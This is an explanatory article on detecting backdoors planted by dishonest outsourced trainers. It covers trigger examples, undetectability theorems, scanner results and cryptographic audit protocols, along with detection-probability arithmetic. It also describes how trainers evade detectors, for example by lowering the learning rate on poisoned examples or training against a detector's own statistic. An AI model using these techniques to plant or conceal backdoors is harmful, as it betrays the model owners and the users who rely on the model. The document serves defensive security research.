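# Verifying outsourced or decentralised training runs for hidden backdoors

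## Training done by others, and why testing the finished model does not rule out a backdoor

Many organisations lack the hardware to train a machine-learning model, so they pay a cloud company or a network of strangers' machines to do it. They hand over the data and instructions and get back the trained model, a very large file of numbers. A dishonest operator can return a model that does everything the customer asked for but misbehaves when a secret cue appears in the input. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. The customer could repeat the entire job and compare the results, but that would cost as much as the job itself. Researchers working on verified training therefore look for ways to limit the risk by re-checking only some of the work.

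The *owner* is the customer who orders the run and will use the model. The *trainer* is the outside party that carries out the run and may be dishonest. The *verifier* re-checks part of the run and can be the owner, another server or a committee. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical owner as an organisation in healthcare, finance or employment that adapts an open model to its own data and hires a provider for the hardware and the skill to run it. Such an owner sees very little of what happens on the provider's machines.

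### One run and one secret phrase

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training changes them a little at a time. In one *training step* the trainer's machine takes a batch (a small set of examples), runs the model on it and measures how wrong the answers are. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In the simplest version the update is

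w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t),

where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient, and η, the learning rate, for the length of the move. A run strings together thousands or millions of these steps. Every so often the trainer saves a *checkpoint*: a copy of the weights at that step, along with the state of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates and that may keep running averages of its own.

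*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A trainer fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often include a guess in the question, and the owner wants the model to give the correct answer, Lima, even when the user guesses Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the trainer puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to the user's guess. The finished model answers "Lima" to ordinary questions, but if the question opens with the phrase and the user guesses Quito, it answers "Quito".

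The phrase is the *trigger*, and the model's learned tendency to repeat the user's guess when the phrase appears is the backdoor. If the owner ordered training on clean questions only, every step whose batch contained a doctored example is an *altered step*, one in which the trainer did something other than the declared computation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended, here the share of triggered questions on which the model repeats the wrong guess. For a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly, is unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so an owner who never types the phrase has no reason to suspect a problem.

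### Poisoned data and dishonest trainers

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who can only tamper with the dataset from attackers who run the training. Someone who only poisons the data adds doctored examples and relies on an honest training run to pick up the association. A dishonest trainer can use as many doctored examples as it likes, because nobody else sees them. It can also lower the learning rate on those examples so that they leave a fainter trace, add a term to the training objective, or edit the weights by hand. Some of the stealthier published attacks need this kind of control. BppAttack, for instance, hides its trigger in a slight coarsening of an image's colours, and the attacker has to control both the data and the training process.

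The right defence depends on whether the backdoor comes from the trainer or from the owner's data. Two well-known methods, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, look for doctored training examples that stand out in the model's internal representations. They need the data that the trainer used, and a dishonest trainer can show the owner a clean dataset after training on a different one. If the doctored examples are already in the dataset that the owner declared, an honest trainer will install the backdoor, and every repeated training step will match the original. Re-checking a run can therefore limit the risk from the trainer, but not the risk from poisoned examples in the owner's dataset.

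Training done by others can be outsourced or decentralised. In outsourced training, one provider carries out the run, so the owner knows who is responsible if something turns out to be wrong. In decentralised training, many participants share the run. Each computes updates on some of the data or handles part of the model, and they combine their contributions as they go. A single dishonest participant controls only a small part of the computation, but honest participants build on its contributions, and the owner may know nothing about any of the participants. Most published experiments concern a single provider.

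### What an accuracy score can miss

Testing a model when it arrives can miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a provider, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism by which a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and it sells that change to applicants. The bank's test measures average performance on the applications it expects to see, and doctored applications are so rare among those that they hardly affect the average.

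Su and colleagues showed that targeted tampering can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Their attacker picks an input and a wrong answer for it, then alters the honest gradient by adding a small multiple of one that pushes the model towards that answer. For each target, the attacker altered a randomly chosen set of 100 steps in a run of 10,000. The attack succeeded for all ten targets on ResNet-152, an image classifier, and all ten on Qwen3-4B, a language model. The image classifier's top-1 accuracy was 93.14% after normal training and 93.06% after the attack, and its top-5 accuracy did not change. The language model's top-1 accuracy per token rose by 0.024 percentage points. The only noticeable change was in the share of whole sequences the language model reproduced exactly, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0%.

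A gap of 0.08 points is eight images in a test set of 10,000. It is also smaller than the variation between honest runs. When Jia and colleagues honestly trained a smaller image classifier five times, its accuracy was 91.77%, give or take 0.17 points. An owner has no honestly trained copy to compare with the delivered model, and even with one could not have concluded anything from a difference this small. The experiment is evidence that benchmark scores are coarse, but it bears only indirectly on backdoors, because it changed the answers to ten specific inputs and did not install a reusable trigger.

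Searching blindly for the trigger is impractical. The language model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), and its trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10^18 four-token strings, so trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. A practical search would have to follow hints in the model's outputs or weights. Whether such hints must exist is a mathematical question that has been answered for some models.

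### The undetectability theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues were the first to define undetectable backdoors precisely. They consider an honest training algorithm that produces classifiers with two possible outputs, and define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Efficient algorithms are those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and they include every test that an owner could realistically run on a large model.

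The broadest theorem concerns an examiner who sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of an online service does. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Practically all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so doubting it offers little reassurance. Under that assumption, *every* training procedure can be given a backdoor that such an examiner cannot detect. The examiner can submit as many inputs as its resources allow and will not find even one on which the tampered model and the original differ. The tampered model is therefore as accurate as the original on any test set the owner chooses. Seeing some doctored inputs does not help an outsider make new ones either, so the trainer can sell the service of doctoring inputs without giving away the key.

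The 2022 results are narrower for an owner who can inspect the weights as well as submit inputs. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. The first is the random Fourier feature network, in which the hidden layer applies cosines to randomly weighted sums of the inputs and only the output layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor in such a network can stay hidden from an examiner who holds all the weights and the training data, provided that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. The second kind has random weights followed by ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. The result for these networks assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the task of noticing that noisy data varies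 slightly too much along one hidden direction with few non-zero entries.

These results apply less to present-day models than the paper's title might suggest. In both weights-visible constructions, the hidden layer keeps its random starting values, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The trainer activates these backdoors by adding the same fixed pattern each time, so anyone who sees a single doctored input can recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the outputs-only backdoor's extra machinery from someone reading the weights, but even that reader could not produce an input that activates it.

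*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extends the result for examiners who can see the weights to networks of many layers and to examiners with unlimited computing power. It bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its chance of flagging a tampered model and its chance of flagging an honest one. For a network whose first layer compresses n inputs into m values, the paper proves that this gap is at most of the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and a hundred values, √(m/n) is one per cent.

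The construction requires that the first layer be a random compressing matrix that training leaves unchanged, that the later layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. The key also gives its holder a different power from the 2022 kind. For any input, the holder can produce a quite different input that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can find even one such pair in reasonable time. In a system that compares faces or documents by their outputs, the holder could use this to create false matches. Someone with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by brute-force search, but honestly trained networks of this type also contain them, so finding one would not prove that the trainer inserted a backdoor.

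How far this applies in practice is an open question. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that turns 784 pixels into 256 values. √(m/n) is then about 0.57, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at that size, and they leave the exact distance for particular networks to later work. Their condition on the later layers also fits ordinary classifiers poorly, because these must reduce their data to a handful of categories at the end.

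Other work covers models closer to those people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove under the sparse PCA assumption that a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier can be undetectable even to someone who can read the weights. The honest model for comparison is the original with a little random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks trained end to end, but undetectability there is a conjecture. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and co-workers that applies to language models. It depends on a cryptographic tool far too slow for practical use, and even its honest models have to contain scrambled circuits. None of these results proves that a backdoor in a standard language model can escape every test when the owner can read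 the weights.

### What inspection still catches

Owners still have reason to look for backdoors. The theorems show that a sufficiently skilled trainer can plant *some* backdoor that no feasible test finds, but most of the backdoors that researchers have built are not of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would generally not meet their definition of undetectable, because such poisoning tends to leave statistical traces.

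Khilar notes that the impossibility results all assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison data needs ordinary training to learn the trigger, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct whatever training can learn in this way. Khilar's own experiment fits the argument. Without running the suspect model, the method compares it with the base model it started from, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and ranks the tokens by how much they stand out against a few clean models trained from the same base. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates.

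Scanners that run the model also have good results. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it has memorised, then ranks recurring phrases as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, across sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. The method also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase to memorise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

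The longest record comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, which began in 2020 and had teams sort clean models from backdoored ones in repeated blind rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a round on large language models in which the best detector from each of four teams scored a perfect 1.0, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Every trigger in that round worked at least 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. A less reliable trigger can therefore help a backdoored model escape detection, though not always,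 and an attacker with many chances to use the trigger may not mind that it sometimes fails.

Jia and colleagues found something similar with Neural Cleanse, a much-studied detector for image classifiers. For each category the classifier can output, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that would push arbitrary images into it. If one category requires an unusually small change, the detector flags the model. Neural Cleanse was designed to detect simple triggers, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. Jia and colleagues planted triggers of this kind but trained on the doctored images with a learning rate one hundredth of the normal one. Neural Cleanse then missed about half of the backdoored models. The test used only ten models per setting, and the low learning rate also weakens the backdoor, so the figure is not a general miss rate. But the evasion requires no cryptography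 and very little effort, and anyone who runs the training can use it.

Khilar's detector has the same problem if the attacker knows how it works. When the attacker added the detector's statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the detector recovered neither of the two triggers tested, at any penalty strength. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy did not change. A trainer can test a model against any published detector and hand it over only once it passes.

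That makes it hard to quantify how much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the trainer planted a backdoor, and runs a scanner that finds 88% of them, roughly the rate of the Microsoft scanner, with no false alarms. If this trainer's backdoor would resemble those the scanner was tested on, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the trainer has trained the model to evade the scanner, the chance stays near 1%, and the owner does not know which case applies. A positive result is also inconclusive, because Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts from their data that behave much like planted triggers and set off the detectors.

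### From the finished model to the run

An owner might try to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies. This works if the doctored inputs differ from normal ones by less than a known amount, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change. Further training by the owner is also unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not in others. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

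All the theorems above concern the finished model, so the remaining option is to check how it was trained. A trainer who plants a backdoor has departed from the declared computation at some point, and a verifier who repeats the right step from the right checkpoint may see the departure even when the backdoor cannot be detected from the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list verified training as a possible defence, but warn that it must also cover the trainer's random numbers, because these are all the trainer alters in their constructions where the weights are visible. They also note that it suits an owner who is buying computing power. An owner who lets the trainer choose the method has no declared computation to compare the run with.

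Repeating every training step would settle the matter, but it would require a second training run, and an owner who could do that on trusted machines would probably not have outsourced the first. If the owner repeats no steps, only benchmarks and scanners are left. The question is therefore how much of the process must be re-checked.

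## Fixing the run in advance so that it can be re-checked

A verifier can repeat a training step only if it knows exactly what went into it: the weights at that moment, the batch, the learning rate and any random numbers. It also has to know that the trainer did not write the record after learning which steps the verifier would look at. Most of the work of a partial check therefore comes before anyone repeats anything. In outline:

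1. The owner fixes the run: the starting weights, the data and its order, the random seeds, the optimiser and the numerical precision.
2. The trainer carries out the run, saves checkpoints and publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to them.
3. Only then does a random draw pick the steps or intervals to re-check.
4. The trainer hands over the checkpoints for those intervals, and the verifier re-runs them.

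### From ownership disputes to checks on training

The idea of recording a training run so that someone else can repeat parts of it comes from disputes over model ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a company to show that it had trained a model that someone else was claiming. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each batch, a fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. To settle a dispute, a verifier re-runs some of the stretches between saved weights. A thief who copied only the final weights has no log, and the paper argued that forging one would take at least as much computing as training. The paper also proposed the log for owners who spread training over workers they do not trust. Other researchers later forged training records that passed the original re-run check,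 as *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to let governments verify that large training runs comply with agreed rules, such as limits on the kinds of data used. Chips would occasionally log the weights in their memory, and the company would have to produce a "training transcript" (data, settings and checkpoints) that accounts for the logged weights.

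A company hiding a forbidden run is a much stronger opponent than a thief, who has no genuine record and wants to spend less than the training cost. The company has the genuine record and might pay double to disguise it. Shavit suggested having the trainer commit to the settings and batches at the start, before it can know where the run will lead, and generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known generator. An owner worried about backdoors is in a similar position to the government in Shavit's proposal, because its trainer also controls the whole run and may care more about the result than about saving computing time.

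In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined a Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. With high probability, the protocol must accept honest trainers and reject any computationally feasible attempt to pass off a different dataset. Their own tools are heuristics, and they do not claim that these tools meet the definition.

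### What the specification has to contain

In the protocol of Su and colleagues, for example, the owner must publish the starting model, the dataset, the number of steps and the list of weights that training may change. A training policy covers the optimiser, the loss function, the batch size, the preprocessing and the stopping rule. Further entries fix the seeds, the data order, the learning-rate schedule and the precision. Anyone can use this information to work out the batch and settings for any step before training begins.

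The trainer needs to declare the numerical precision in advance. Computers round after every operation, so a run in 16-bit arithmetic drifts away from the same run in 32-bit arithmetic, and a trainer free to choose the precision could blame a mismatch on rounding. Some differences remain even when both sides use the declared precision, so many schemes also need a tolerance for mismatches.

Owners often do not know the right learning rate or architecture until someone has tried a few. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets the trainer experiment freely before posting a "blueprint" that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure of one candidate run. The trainer then trains under that blueprint. If the run fails, the trainer posts another, and a public ledger keeps them all. The check covers the posted run but not how the trainer arrived at the blueprint, so an owner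 who distrusts the trainer should review the blueprint as carefully as a stranger's code before accepting it.

Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into any such scheme because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody can list the batches beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it. The trainer can still commit to the checkpoints of such a run, but the specification has to fix the rule that generates the data instead of the data itself.

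### Commitments and Merkle trees

A single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so the trainer will not want to send every one, but the verifier still needs to know that the trainer cannot change them later. The trainer can publish a *commitment* to each checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the file computed with a cryptographic hash function. The fingerprint is typically 256 bits, whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same fingerprint. When the trainer later hands over a checkpoint, the verifier can hash it and compare the result with the commitment.

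The trainer could publish one fingerprint per checkpoint, but the list would grow with the run. It could hash all the checkpoints together, but then it would have to send all of them to prove anything about one. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. Suppose a run leaves four checkpoints, C0 to C3. The trainer hashes each one together with its position:

h0 = H(0, C0), h1 = H(1, C1), h2 = H(2, C2), h3 = H(3, C3).

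It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

h01 = H(h0, h1), h23 = H(h2, h3), root = H(h01, h23).

The trainer publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for C2, the trainer sends C2 along with h3 and h01. The verifier computes h2 from C2, combines it with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23, and checks that the result equals the published root. A trainer who substituted a different C2 would get a different root. The position numbers stop the trainer from passing off C1 as C2. The proof needs two extra fingerprints for four leaves and 20 for a million, because each level of the tree has half as many fingerprints as the level below it.

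A dataset can have its own tree. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each leaf combines an example's identifier, its label and the fingerprints of its files, so flipping a single label changes the root. A verifier can then confirm that the batch in a re-run came from the owner's dataset without downloading the rest of the data.

Keeping these records adds little overhead. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured it in *ReplayAudit* when fine-tuning language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Fingerprinting the training state at every step added at most 0.74% to the time per step, and committing and saving checkpoints added at most another 0.20%. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable added far more overhead.

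A root shows only that the trainer has not changed its files since publishing the root. The trainer may have invented those files, so checking that C2 follows from C1 requires a re-run.

To allow a re-run, a checkpoint must contain more than the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Xia and colleagues also save the random number generator's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the place in the data. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch will still diverge if their running averages differ, so a trainer who had not committed to the averages could look for values that make an altered step appear honest. Su and colleagues commit to the optimiser's state and check it for consistency, but their security claims do not cover attacks aimed directly at that state.

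Using a toy two-layer model, Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the record to see what the check would miss. Without a fingerprint of the specification in each step's record, it missed a swap of the base model. When the record left out the batch, the trainer could use data from outside the commitment. When it left out the checkpoint, a forged checkpoint in the last interval passed.

### Drawing the sample last

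If the verifier announces before training that it will re-run steps 40, 310 and 725, a dishonest trainer can do those three correctly and whatever it likes in the others. Any selection rule that the trainer can work out in advance has the same flaw. Jia and colleagues' 2021 scheme saved effort by re-running only the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data). That makes sense against a thief who takes shortcuts, but a trainer who knows the rule knows that small changes will go unchecked.

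The remedy is to choose the steps to re-check at random, after the trainer has committed to its records. In the protocol that Xia and colleagues describe, after the last step the trainer publishes a seal containing the Merkle root of all the step records and a fingerprint of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges the seal, then takes the next value from drand, a public service that publishes a fresh random number every few seconds. It hashes that value together with a fingerprint of the sealed records and uses the result to pick the steps.

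Nobody could have known that random number when the trainer sealed its records, so which steps are drawn is independent of which steps were altered. If the verifier draws 5% of steps uniformly in this way, each altered step has a 5% chance of being selected, whatever the trainer knew or planned. The formulas for detection probability assume this independence.

A trainer could still manipulate the draw if it were allowed to submit several seals, see which sample each one produced and keep the seal with the sample that suited it best. The protocol therefore has to accept only one seal and fix beforehand which random number will be used. Xia and colleagues used drand in a 20-step run of the toy model, where it selected steps 6, 7 and 13, including the fabricated step, 7. Their main experiment, on a model with 7 billion parameters, used random numbers generated locally after the seal. That is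 enough if only the owner needs to be convinced, but a trainer who could lose a deposit would want a draw that the owner cannot rig either.

Waiting until the end of the run also means storing every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues propose committing at the end of each epoch, drawing from that epoch straight away and deleting everything not drawn, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They note that if the verifier will check only ten segments and has already drawn ten, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Their experiments did not test this weakness, because none of the simulated cheats reacted to the draws.

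*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a version that decides separately for each step whether to check it. The system records short summaries of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch before the update, and of the new weights and state after it. It then uses a random number to decide whether that step will be checked. If the numbers are independent of one another and the trainer cannot predict or influence them, earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones, and an altered step is equally likely to be checked wherever it falls in the run. However, the verifier no longer knows in advance exactly how many steps it will have to check.

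### Joining the intervals

The four checkpoints in the example mark out three intervals: C0 to C1, C1 to C2 and C2 to C3. If the trainer commits to the start and end of each interval separately, it could give C1 as the end of the first interval and slightly different weights, C1′, as the start of the second. Both intervals would re-run perfectly, because the change from C1 to C1′ falls between them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case in their own protocol, where a trainer could commit segments from one run and deliver the model from another. The verifier can close the gap just by comparing fingerprints to check that each interval ends with the same weights the next one starts with, and that the last ends with the delivered model.

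In Su and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to a single sequence of checkpoints, so the end of one interval and the start of the next are the same leaf of the Merkle tree. The verifier checks the first checkpoint against the owner's starting model and the last against the delivered model. It also checks that the weights meant to stay frozen have not changed.

Leaving rounding differences aside, if the trainer delivers any model other than the one the owner's specification produces, at least one interval in such a chain will not give its committed end when re-run from its committed start.

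However, there may be only one such interval. After an altered step, the trainer can follow the specification exactly, and every later interval will re-run correctly from the altered weights. A verifier who re-runs only C2 to C3 learns nothing about what happened between C0 and C1. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a single tampered segment had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being in the sample.

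### Seeds, data order and dropout

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, to shuffle the data and, in many models, to switch off parts of the network temporarily. If the trainer picks these numbers, it can choose ones that help it plant a backdoor. Every step will still re-run correctly, because the verifier repeats it with the same numbers.

The clearest case is the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for random Fourier feature networks, in which the trainer alters only the random numbers. A verifier who accepted those numbers and repeated all of the training would find no mismatch. A trainer can also exploit the order of the data. *Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which rearranging the batches, without changing the dataset, slowed training or induced behaviour the attacker had chosen.

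Choi and colleagues take the choice away by computing the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d1), H(d2), …, H(da), r ),

where d1 to da are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a 32-bit number. Two publicly known generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives a new seed and an unrelated order, so nobody can tailor examples to the place in the run where they will appear. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the examples alone. When data arrives in batches over time, each new dataset gets its own seed before training on it begins.

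The trainer chooses r in this scheme so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data, which gives it about 4.3 billion possible seeds to choose from. In outsourced training, the owner can choose r instead. An owner who also supplied all the data could pick the whole seed. If some examples came from outside, deriving the seed from the finished dataset still helps, because the suppliers of those examples cannot know the training order in advance.

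Choi and colleagues also found a way to test, with little compute, whether the trainer used the data in the declared order. A language model's memorisation is slightly stronger for examples it was just trained on than for others, and the effect fades as training continues. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints was strongest at the second. Testing 1% of the examples from every such interval would take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

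This test covers the whole run, so a trainer cannot escape it through a lucky draw, but the verifier can only test examples it knows about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub amounting to 5% of one stretch, the memorisation test detected nothing unusual. However, the weights had moved noticeably further than in neighbouring stretches, and re-running the stretch exposed the addition. They say their method does not cover small-scale additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

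Dropout is another source of randomness. At each training step it switches off randomly chosen units in a layer, which helps the model generalise. The pattern of on and off units is called the *mask*. A trainer who selects the masks can degrade the model or implant a particular behaviour, then attribute the result to chance.

Lee and colleagues make the trainer derive each dropout mask from a seed that the verifier can check. The trainer hashes the model's name, the step, the batch, the layer and a fresh number from the verifier, signs the result with a secret key, and expands the signature into the mask. A cryptographic proof shows that the layer applied this mask, without revealing the data passing through it. The check caught all three kinds of tampering they tried: replacing the seed, misstating the share of units switched off, and altering the layer's values. Proofs took longer for larger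 layers, and they suggest proving only a random sample of layers or steps.

The signature is a weak point because a determined trainer would still have some choice of mask. Lee and colleagues use Ed25519, which they note is not a standard verifiable random function. Ed25519 software normally produces one signature per message, but the key holder can produce others that also pass verification. A verifier who is allowed to see the data and re-run the step needs neither the signature nor the proof. The specification can require each mask to be derived from the owner's seed and the step number, and the re-run will reproduce it.

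### Backdoors in the owner's own data, weights and code

A re-run shows that the trainer followed the declared procedure in the intervals the verifier repeated. If that procedure produces a backdoor, the re-run will too. For this reason, Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the owner has already committed to from the scope of their audit.

The same applies to the starting weights. Many owners fine-tune a downloaded model, and if its maker planted a backdoor, C0 already contains it. Every interval can then re-run correctly while the backdoor survives into the delivered model. Jia and colleagues' 2021 scheme required a training record for borrowed starting weights as well, and so on back to a random start. An owner can do this only if the maker of the base model kept such a record and will share it.

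Code can carry a backdoor too. If a preprocessing script adds a trigger to a few examples, the verifier will run the same script as part of the declared computation and find no mismatch. The owner therefore has to inspect its data, starting weights and code in addition to having the run re-checked. Re-checking makes inspecting the data more useful, because it gives evidence that the trainer used that dataset.

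## How the share of steps re-checked sets the chance of detection

Suppose a run has N steps, the trainer altered d of them, and the verifier re-checks q steps drawn at random after the trainer has committed to its records. If re-running an altered step always exposes it, the trainer escapes detection only when all q re-checked steps are unaltered.

There are C(N, q) ways to choose q different steps out of N, and a fair draw makes each of them equally likely. In C(N − d, q) of these, all the chosen steps are honest. The chance of missing every altered step is therefore

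miss = C(N − d, q) / C(N, q).

With ten steps, two of them altered and three re-checked, this is 56/120, or about 47%.

A more convenient form comes from taking the altered steps one at a time. The first stays out of the sample with probability (N − q)/N. If it does, it occupies one of the N − q unchecked places, so the second stays out with probability (N − q − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

miss = (N − q)/N × (N − q − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with d factors in all.

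In the small example that is 7/10 × 6/9, again 47%. The first factor equals 1 − f, where f = q/N is the audit rate, and each later factor is slightly smaller. So the miss chance is never more than

(1 − f)^d,

and in a long run with few altered steps it is very close to that. For a run of 200 steps with ten re-checked, Xia and colleagues give exact detection probabilities of 5.00%, 22.83% and 40.85% for one, five and ten altered steps. The short formula gives 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%, so it errs slightly on the cautious side. If the verifier decides separately for each step, with probability f, whether to check it, the short formula is exact.

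The same arithmetic held in an experiment on cloud storage. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 stored objects in which the experimenters flipped one bit in each of ten objects. Random samples of 300 objects included at least one of the ten 97% of the time, which matches the predicted probability of 1 − 0.7^10.

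### The audit rate needed for 95% detection

An owner usually starts from the miss chance it can accept and wants to know how much to re-check. Solving the short formula for f gives

f = 1 − (miss chance)^(1/d).

| Altered steps (d) | Audit rate for 95% detection | Steps re-checked in a run of 100,000 | Audit rate for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 25,900 | 37% |
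| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 | 4.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,190 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 0.46% |

Most of the table can be worked out mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large d the rate for 95% detection is about 3/d, which means the sample should contain about three altered steps on average. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, call this the Rule of Three and use it to decide how many voting precincts to recount by hand. Rivest's earlier formula, in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006), sets the rate at 1 − e^(−3/d), which reproduces the whole 95% column, including the first row.

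In the first row, the trainer alters only one step (d = 1), so the chance of missing it is 1 − f and the chance of detecting it is f, the share of steps re-checked. Re-checking half the run therefore gives only a 50% chance of finding the altered step. Re-checking a small share of steps is likely to detect tampering only when the trainer has to alter many steps.

Jia and colleagues state the same worst case for their scheme, in which other servers repeat some stretches of the run. If a single altered step is enough to plant a backdoor, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that they repeat. In one of their examples, a run on a standard set of small images divides into 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Each repeated stretch adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance of detection, so the servers would have to repeat 43 of the 45 to reach 95%.

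### Why the length of the run drops out

The required audit rate f does not depend on N, the number of steps in the run. If the trainer altered 250 steps, an audit rate of 1.2% is enough whether the run has 100,000 steps or a million. Each altered step has a chance f of being re-checked, and adding unaltered steps does not change that chance as long as the verifier re-checks the same share.

The number of checks needed grows with the length of the run, from about 1,190 to about 11,900 in this example. It stays constant only if the trainer alters a fixed share of the steps. When 1% of steps are altered, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection in a run of any length. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether it comes from a cup or a beach. The comparison may not fit backdoors, because a trainer planting one may need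 a certain number of altered steps and have no reason to alter more in a longer run.

Some US states require officials to recount a fixed percentage of precincts, such as 1% in California. Aslam and colleagues criticise these rules because the right percentage depends on how much fraud the audit has to find. Re-checking 1% of the steps in a training run would have a 10% chance of detecting tampering if ten steps were altered and a 63% chance if 100 were, and would almost certainly detect it if 1,000 were.

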